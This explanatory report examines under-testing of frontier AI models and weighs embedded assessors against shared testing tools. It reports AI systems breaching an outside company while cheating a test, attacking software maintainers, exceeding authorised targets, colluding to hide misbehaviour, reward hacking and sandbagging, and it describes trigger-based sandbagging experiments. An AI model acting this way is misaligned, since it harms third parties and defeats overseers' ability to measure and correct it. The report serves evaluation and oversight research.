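# On-site audits and shared testing tools as remedies for under-tested AI models

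## What is under-testing, and what are the two proposed remedies?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, called developers here, run most of the safety tests on those models themselves. They use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, let their own staff use it, or sell it to the public. Under-testing is testing that is too weak, too narrow, too late or too short to support the safety claim that the developer bases on it. The two proposed remedies are to have outside assessors work inside the company for weeks or months and to give them the company's own testing tools. An assessor is any outside person or body that tests a developer's models or checks its practices; journalists and developers also use the terms "evaluator" and "auditor".

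OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both announced plans to let assessors work inside their companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and investigates incidents. Apollo Research specialises in the study of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer never intended. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI systems behave. The UK government has the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, succeeded the US AI Safety Institute.

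### From test result to decision

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The methods vary in cost and labour. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes automated question sets, in which a second AI model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts, and agent tasks, in which the model must take many steps, for instance to find a hidden string of text on a target computer. Specialists also probe models by hand, and some studies compare people who work with the model against people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

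An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence or a standard. If an evaluation established that a model can write a working cyberattack, an audit might examine the developer's claim that its monitoring would have caught the attempt.

Developers publish frameworks that explain how test results lead to decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, describes a common pattern of two assessments. A company's staff first measure whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If it has, they add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

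OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. For example, a model reaches the High biological and chemical threshold if it gives meaningful help to someone with only a basic technical background in creating a known threat. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model, with scores set in advance that indicate it may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study by specialists or outside assessors. Models need adequate safeguards before release if they reach High, and during development if they reach Critical. The group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership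 decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising this framework, so the details may change.

Test results sometimes change what developers do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that, after additional evaluations, the company concluded that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company also paused internal training at times and held back a later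 model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The final checkpoint is closest to what the public gets, but staff and automated agents inside the company may have worked with earlier ones for a long time.

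Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The AI Security Institute lists several ways to do it: improving prompts, changing model settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its refusals, and building software around it. This software, called the harness, gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and sets the memory and number of steps available for the task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's scores under weak and strong elicitation.

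Limited access also restricts what testers can try. With black-box access, an assessor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. With white-box access, the assessor can also examine the model's internal workings, such as the numerical activity in the network while it composes an answer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside assessors need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks, but much of their paper is about how to give such access without exposing the developer's secrets.

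### Four ways to test too little

Weak elicitation is the most technical form of under-testing. OpenAI's stated policy is to test with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best harness available. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. The AI Security Institute concedes that it has a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much from a model as a well-motivated attacker would. Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their harness on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

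A developer can also leave a risk area out of its testing. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. Its work on harmful manipulation, such as influence operations aimed at elections, is still at an early stage, and it argues that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than evaluations before release. The argument has some merit, since an influence campaign may be visible only in a pattern of use across many accounts. OpenAI is also open about the omission, but it becomes under-testing if someone cites the evaluations as evidence that the model is safe in general. Testing can also be incomplete within an area that a developer does cover. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly between cyber domains, so a low score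 in one is weak evidence about the others.

Testing at the wrong stage usually means testing only before public release, by which time the company is already using the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside assessors often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. It gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents, trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo had an interest in its conclusion because it was seeking a role as an assessor inside a developer, and it has since obtained one at OpenAI. Its point about timing still holds, because a test of the finished model cannot prevent something that an unfinished one has already done. Developers can also fail to test at the right time after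 release. The AI Security Institute recommends new tests when a developer connects a model to new tools or opens it to further training, and when outsiders discover better ways to use it.

Models are also under-tested because assessors lack time. The AI Security Institute's quick, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and the institute has low confidence that they find a model's most advanced abilities. Its most thorough tests take several weeks. Outside assessors often get less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before its release and cut the scope of its work to fit, but got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR, which reported the case, also quoted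 the head of policy at Palisade Research, another testing organisation, as saying that assessors often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. A developer's own staff can start much earlier, but the public rarely learns how long they spent.

The forms of under-testing reinforce one another. A strong harness takes time to build, so a short deadline tends to produce weak elicitation. A short deadline also forces testers to drop whole risk areas.

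### Two problems that look similar

A reassuring test result can be wrong even when the testers did their work properly, because the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately responding to a test in a way that departs significantly from how it performs in real conditions. Assessors worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Under-testing is a failure of the testers, and more ordinary effort will usually reduce it, but a sandbagging model may keep holding back through a longer test with better tools. OpenAI therefore says that it would need either an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried. In practice, under-testing and sandbagging can be hard to tell apart, because further training on the test tasks can raise the score in both cases, and testers cannot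 identify the cause from a low score alone.

Misreporting means that a developer reports its tests misleadingly. A company may run thorough evaluations and then publish only the flattering results, or describe a worrying result as minor. The remedy is an audit of the company's records. Outsiders can find it hard to tell misreporting from under-testing. Developers publish results in a document called a system card when they release a model, but NPR found that they can give few details of how they reached those results.

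### An invented example

In a made-up example, a developer has 100 tasks that stand in for the steps of a serious cyberattack. Its framework requires safeguards for any model that solves 50 or more. Staff begin with a plain harness, which gives the model a command line, 20 steps and one attempt at each task. The model solves 30. They then build a stronger harness with a debugger, a file for notes, 200 steps and five attempts, and the same model solves 60.

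With the plain harness, the model scores 20 tasks below the threshold, and the developer sells it without safeguards. With the strong harness, it scores 10 tasks above the threshold, and the developer must build safeguards before selling it. The choice of harness determines whether safeguards are required because the threshold falls within this 30-task elicitation gap. If the threshold had been 70, both tests would have led to release without safeguards, and if it had been 25, both would have led to safeguards.

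The developer could try to correct for weak elicitation by adding a margin to the score. The margin would have to be at least 20 tasks to lead to the right decision here, but a company that never built the strong harness would have no good way of knowing this. The model's limit is also above 60, since an attacker with several months might get it to 75. A strong harness can also overstate what the model could do in a real attack. Allowing five attempts is fair if the attacker can retry freely, but not if one failure would alert the target. The harness therefore has to match the threat the developer has in mind, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it does.

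Suppose the company publishes only "30 of 100". The statement is true, and an assessor with black-box access and a plain harness of its own would probably get something close to 30 and appear to confirm the result.

### The two remedies

The first proposed remedy is the on-site audit, in which assessors work inside the developer for a set period or permanently. Supporters call these assessors embedded evaluators. In the full version, they have employee-level access, meaning they can use systems and documents and speak to staff much as an employee doing similar work could. Anthropic has promised this kind of access, under which assessors could observe training and speak with staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor. OpenAI's first pilots, announced in November,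 are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one that places six people inside the company for four months. Working on site helps most with testing at the wrong stage, because the assessor can examine early checkpoints and the model's conduct in internal use. It also gives assessors more time if they arrive well before a launch. It can expose missing risk areas if assessors may choose their own questions or review the developer's list of tests, as Transluce is to do with OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It does little about weak elicitation unless the assessor also gets the tools and computing power to run stronger tests.

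The second remedy is to share the testing tools. A developer would let assessors use its harness, its test environments and perhaps the version of the model that rarely refuses, either on its premises or over a secure connection. This addresses weak elicitation, since an assessor who receives the strong harness in the invented example gets the 60. It also saves time, because assessors need not spend a ten-day window rebuilding software that the company already has, and they could add their own tasks in areas the developer skipped. Shared tools do not fix testing at the wrong stage unless the developer also hands over early checkpoints. Assessors also inherit any faults in the tools, so if the company's harness is the plain one, they will reproduce the 30. The Frontier Model Forum draws a related distinction between confirming a developer's result by repeating its tests and probing the result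 with independent methods. It warns that faithful repetition needs a near-identical model and full documentation, down to the exact prompts, which is often hard to arrange, and that some infrastructure cannot be shared securely.

The two remedies overlap. METR wrote in October that independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally come with access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this passage with the narrower terms of the November agreements. On METR's view, employee-level access already includes the tools. A developer can still adopt one remedy without the other, either by hosting an assessor in its offices for months while withholding its best harness, or by sharing the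 harness with a remote assessor who never meets an employee.

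## Do developers test too little, and how much do better tools change the result?

Both remedies would take up developers' staff time and require them to reveal some secrets, so the case for them depends on how much the developers' own tests miss. Outsiders seldom see those tests, so people who think developers test too little rely on an argument about incentives, on experiments in which researchers change the harness and measure how much the score changes, and on a few cases in which an outsider tested the same model as the developer.

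### The incentive argument

The argument that developers test too little rests on three premises: testing takes time and money, a bad result is a greater burden because it can delay a release or require new safeguards, and the developer chooses the test, including the tools and when to stop. The developer therefore has good reason to double-check an alarming result and little reason to double-check a reassuring one, so its tests will tend to make models look safer than they are. This can happen without bad faith, because a team with a launch date and a low score has no pressing reason to spend another two weeks on a better harness.

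Developers usually find time harder to spare than money. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that longer outside evaluations need more supervision from the developer's staff and can delay a release. Some tests also need equipment and skills that few organisations have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. This took so many resources that the company asked outsiders to review its method instead of repeating the experiment (OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Competition adds to the pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that careful developers pay more for safety, while less cautious ones can make similar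 claims for less money.

Bad news can be very expensive for a developer. During its preparations for Astra, OpenAI paused a big training run and restarted it only on 28 August 2026, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Missing a danger could be even more damaging, so a far-sighted company might prefer to learn of it early. But a bad result hurts the developer immediately, whereas the harm from a missed danger is uncertain, comes later and falls partly on other people. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as an example of how a disaster at one company can set back a whole industry, including its safer firms.

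Developers also have considerable control over outside tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, assessors with special access typically work under one-off contracts, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. Developers' published frameworks limit their freedom somewhat by setting out in advance which findings call for safeguards, but developers still judge how much elicitation is enough.

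### Do developers have reasons to test well?

Developers have a commercial reason to get the most out of their models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff were puzzled in July 2026 when GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship before Astra, scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. They carefully studied its attempts, traced much of the trouble to two settings in the harness, and published a much higher score. Developers would have less reason to investigate a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, because it would not embarrass them.

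Commercial incentives help most when a product and a dangerous use require the same skill. A company that sells a coding agent will build a harness that gets excellent programming out of the model, and much the same harness will work for cyberattacks and automated AI research. Few customers pay for help with dangerous pathogens, so developers have less reason to build the tools that would show how much help a model could give. Even in cybersecurity, a product's harness may be weaker than one an attacker would build. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness that carried a method for bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards from one step of a task to the next.

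Fear of liability should also encourage testing, but it can discourage it too. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can reveal problems before they become costly incidents, give a developer evidence to use in court, and supply the data that insurers need; some insurers currently exclude AI harms altogether. But if a thorough test finds a danger and the company releases the model anyway, a claimant could use the test record, which a weak test would not have created. The threat of a lawsuit improves testing only if courts would also hold a company responsible for not looking for dangers.

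The strongest evidence against the incentive argument is that developers sometimes disclose alarming results about themselves, which a company that cared only about appearances would not do. OpenAI placed Astra at its own Critical level. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases in a test of whether models stay within their instructions. METR (2026) records that OpenAI told it about internal incidents, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

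However, OpenAI published the 48% figure in the launch announcement for Astra, which scored 0% on the same test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, pointed out that the announcement omitted less flattering findings by outside assessors, which OpenAI had put in the longer system card. This is more a problem of emphasis than of weak testing, but it suggests that developers disclose bad results more readily when they concern an older model.

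The incentive argument is therefore a good reason to expect some bias, which should be worst close to a launch and for dangerous abilities with little commercial use. The size of the bias can't be inferred from incentives alone, since it depends partly on how much a weak test can miss.

### One model under two harnesses

A striking recent measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal, and their score depends on how few moves they need compared with people. Humans can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, on 3 September 2026, reports Astra's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness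 uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a process called compaction, so that the model can go on using what it has learned.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (thousands of US dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
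| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. The standard harness results are worrying for anyone trying to find a model's limit. A tester who had only that harness would have seen the score climb from 17.5% to 62.7% as reasoning went from low to maximum, and could easily have concluded that 62.7% was close to the ceiling.

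These results do not show that OpenAI under-tested Astra. ARC Prize deliberately ran the weaker test to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. OpenAI already knew about the better settings and used them in its products. The games don't measure a dangerous ability, and a high score was good publicity. The comparison does show how far an honest assessor with a generic harness could underestimate a model. Astra's adapter scores are also so close to 100% that the benchmark cannot measure further gains from better tools.

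OpenAI's earlier investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol explains why memory made such a difference. Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about one sixth as much text. OpenAI ran these tests itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

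Both settings are ordinary options in the interface that OpenAI sells to outside programmers, so an assessor who knew they mattered could have used them without special access. OpenAI says it now gives assessors specific guidance on maximum elicitation and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. For this kind of elicitation gap, sharing advice may help nearly as much as sharing software.

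Comparing scores from different harnesses is also misleading. According to TNW, many outlets, including itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison, using the standard harness for both, is 62.7% to 7.8%. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The higher score is a vendor's figure for its own product, and the gap shows the harness's effect only if both scores come from the same games.

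### Does the gap hold up elsewhere?

Researchers have also found sizeable gaps between harnesses on other tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared the same models in different harnesses, or scaffolds, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants that often require several steps and the use of tools. Before the experiment, the researchers set a threshold of 10 percentage points for the gap in at least one model on the easiest questions. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, exceeded it in all three analyses of the data, and most models showed larger gaps at the next level of difficulty. The paper compares its results with an earlier elicitation gap of roughly 30 points that Pimpale and colleagues reported for a single model.

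*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which changing the harness moved the success rate by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. It argues that the harness now limits performance on long tasks more than the model does. But the relative size of the two effects depends on how similar the models are, and the paper acknowledges that it has only an informal test of which models count as comparable.

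Other experiments found that better tools made much less difference. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave AI research and development tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code in three settings: a shared harness, the harness built by each model's own developer, and an open-source one. Each model's best score from three runs varied by at most 0.035 across the harnesses, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Average scores varied slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi, which suggests that the harness mainly affected how reliably the model did its best work. The result matters for safety because AI self-improvement is one of the areas OpenAI's framework covers.

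*What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026) reports the newest and most sceptical result. It tested whether changing the harness moves a score more than repeating the run unchanged, a comparison that earlier work had rarely made. No harness led consistently across seven models. Some pairings of model and harness did better than others, but whether a harness helped or hurt depended on the model. The paper also cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

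These findings conflict less than they appear to. *Beyond Final Scores* compared mature harnesses, each built by a team that wanted a working coding agent. On ARC-AGI-3, one harness discarded the model's reasoning and the other kept it. The largest gaps seem to come from a missing or broken part. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a case that fits this reading, where a harness scored 19.1% with minimal code connecting it to a benchmark and 73.4% with the full version of that code. An assessor who starts from a good public coding agent, and checks that it works properly with the test, may already be close to the developer's result on software tasks. However, the direction of the effects changes, so a harness that suited the last model may not suit the next, which strengthens the case for sharing tools.

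Researchers disagree about whether better models depend less on their harness. On GAIA, the gap did not shrink as models improved, and among Anthropic's models it grew on the harder questions. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When a model needed most of the credit to pass, the success rates of models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of -0.73, on a scale from -1 to 1). When a model needed full credit, this pattern disappeared (+0.16). Full credit is often the better measure of danger, because an attack that fails at the last step may do no harm. However, ten models are too few to settle the question.

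The token budget also changes the result. According to OpenAI's playbook, models performed up to 59% better on the AI Security Institute's simulated computer networks when they could use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) instead of 10 million, and performance was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction. These two results deserve more weight than those from the puzzle games because they measure an ability that developers' frameworks treat as dangerous. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which varied the budget within one simple harness, describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might improve performance further.

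Testers can also overestimate what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the test. Tools that let a model try harder also give it more opportunities to cheat, so testers who use them need time to read the results.

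### How much time outsiders get

SecureBio's short window with Astra was not unusual. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the figures that developers and assessors had published by spring 2026. An AI model did the research, with spot checks and corrections, and many releases have no published figure, so the list may not represent the industry. The table shows the cases where the length of access or testing is clearest.

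| Model and release date | Assessor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | less than 1 week |
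| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving its first checkpoint four weeks before the release and spending three weeks on the evaluation. The early history suggests that outsiders once had longer, though the figures don't show a steady decline. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, but it did not publish how long each had access. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI later gave testers a few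 days for evaluations that had once had weeks or months.

Short testing windows can limit what assessors are able to do. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. It expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, assessors can find obvious vulnerabilities but usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests. During a longer window, however, the developer may change the model and release a different version from the one the assessor tested.

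These numbers measure how thoroughly outsiders can check a developer's work. They reveal little about the work itself.

### When outsiders tested the same model

The review of gpt-oss is the clearest case in which outsiders improved a developer's test. Over several weeks, assessors examined OpenAI's method for training the model to be dangerous and recommended changes. OpenAI altered the final procedure, recorded which suggestions it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR (2025) published a summary of its own advice. The changes show that OpenAI came to think its original test was too weak. OpenAI had also asked for the criticism and acted on it before publishing the results.

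Other assessors largely agreed with the developer. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement on earlier models. It estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate as 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. For Astra, the security firm Irregular found a sharp rise in cyber capability, which fits OpenAI's decision to place the model at Critical. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the browser's protective barrier, so the attack would not by itself have taken over an ordinary user's browser. Agreement can be hard for outsiders to check. For GPT-5, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

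Outside assessors found problems with Astra's conduct that OpenAI's headline test did not. That test, which was new and informed by the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, measured whether a model given a hard or impossible task would exceed its authority, and Astra did so 0% of the time. In the outside assessments described in the system card, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the volunteers and companies who maintain open-source software, and created fake identities. Both results can be true because the assessors posed different problems. They illustrate how a developer can test well for a kind of failure that has already happened and still miss a new one.

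GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. OpenAI reports that Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the target network. The institute had not told the agents which uses of the open internet were allowed, and it says this may have contributed. OpenAI's own test also found that Sol often overstepped, so the outside result mostly supports the developer's.

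The evidence is strong that a poor harness can hide much of a model's ability, and fairly strong that outside assessors get too little time. The evidence that developers' own tests are commonly too weak is weaker. In none of the assessments above did an outsider rerun a developer's own test of a dangerous ability with better tools and get a score over a threshold that the developer said the model had not reached. Such a result would be far more convincing.

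The available cases also come from the developers most willing to accept scrutiny. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few companies, and that companies often updated their systems without giving assessors access to reassess them. Developers that don't take part may test as well as the others or much worse, and the public has little way to tell.

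More testing before release would also leave some questions open. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models that misbehave much less in tests may only have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

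## How much access does an assessor need to detect under-testing?

Some parts of detecting under-testing need much less access than detecting a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour. The assessor needs access to the model to learn what it can do, and access to records and people to learn how the developer tested it. In the invented example, an assessor who ran the model with the strong harness would find that the published score of 30 was too low. An assessor who read the test log without running the model would see that staff had allowed only 20 steps and one attempt at each task. That would be enough to object to the test, but not to say how far the score would rise.

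### The ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reported that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside assessors could do little more than query leading companies' models and read some background documents. Besides black-box and white-box access, the paper describes grey-box access, which reveals some internal information, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, and "outside-the-box access", which covers the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results.

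Casper and colleagues argued mainly that a tester can prove a fault exists by finding an input that makes the model misbehave, but that no finite number of harmless answers can prove the model has no such fault. Internal access makes the search more efficient because the tester can calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail. Researchers had developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by working them out on an open model first. Casper and colleagues also saw value in background information, such as the right settings for further training, which a developer may need weeks or months to find, and the results of the developer's own tests, which help an assessor focus on what those tests left out.

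Real agreements mix these kinds of access, and an assessor can have a higher level without a lower one. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

| Access | Under-testing that becomes detectable | What stays hidden |
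|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Weak elicitation, if the assessor beats a published score; missing risk areas, if the assessor finds a danger that the system card ignores | Testing at the wrong stage; too little time |
| Versions without refusals or filters | Weak elicitation and missing risk areas that the model's refusals concealed | Testing at the wrong stage; too little time |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written working) | Weak elicitation caused by a poor harness, if the model ran out of steps or lacked a tool | Missing risk areas that the assessor does not test either; testing at the wrong stage; too little time |
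| Fine-tuning (further training) | Weak elicitation that better prompts do not cure | The same as for reasoning traces |
| Model internals | Weak tests of conduct, if the model recognised the test without writing so | The same as for reasoning traces |
| Training checkpoints and data | Testing at the wrong stage, if an early checkpoint already had a dangerous ability; missing risk areas, if the data cover a dangerous topic that nobody tested | Too little time; how hard the developer tried to elicit the ability |
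| Internal documents | All four forms, as far as staff recorded them | Whether a better test would have changed the result; anything unrecorded |
| Conversations with staff | Missing risk areas and too little time, if staff explain which tests they dropped; undocumented shortcuts in elicitation; internal use before testing | Whether a better test would have changed the result; anything staff do not know or will not say |

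An assessor could query a model at length without learning how many days the developer spent testing it, but could find out quickly from a test calendar. Access to documents and staff therefore matters more for detecting under-testing than its place near the top of the access ladder suggests, though an assessor who has nothing else depends on the developer's honesty.

Fine-tuning and model internals are the hardest rows to judge, because a positive finding can have more than one explanation.

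### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

A model's score may rise after further training because earlier tests elicited its abilities poorly, because it had been sandbagging, or because the training taught it something new. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest that shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three performed honestly, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion.

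A second team, which did not know how the models had been trained, spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, and the only one it declared fit for release turned out to be underperforming. With permission to train the models and up to 80 more person-hours, the team classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance.

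Fine-tuning was much better at recovering ability than at detecting deception. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the researchers confirmed this for one only after the contest. The same training sometimes raised an honest model's score too, so a rise did not show which models were deceptive.

That ambiguity matters less for an assessor looking for under-testing. If one worked example lifts a model over a safety threshold, the developer's score underestimated what the model could do, whichever explanation is right. The assessor should report how much training the rise took, because one example is unlikely to teach a model a new skill but thousands might. The result matters even if ordinary users cannot train the model, because someone who steals it could.

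The method succeeded only when the worked example came from the same kind of task as the test. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, failed. An assessor who wants to know whether a model could help with a difficult attack would therefore need a correct example of part of that attack. The team also ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges, where one of the two models was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed the underperformance. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial underperformance may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

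### The case for looking inside the model

In May 2026, Apollo Research published *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* with AVERI, where Brundage works. The paper argues that assessors need access to a model's internals because models can notice a test and change their behaviour, an ability called evaluation awareness. Assessors usually look for signs of this awareness in reasoning traces, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

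Apollo supports the argument with two kinds of evidence. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. When they removed passages in which it speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model and detected unwritten awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness in the written reasoning. An assessor who read only the written reasoning would have missed most of this awareness.

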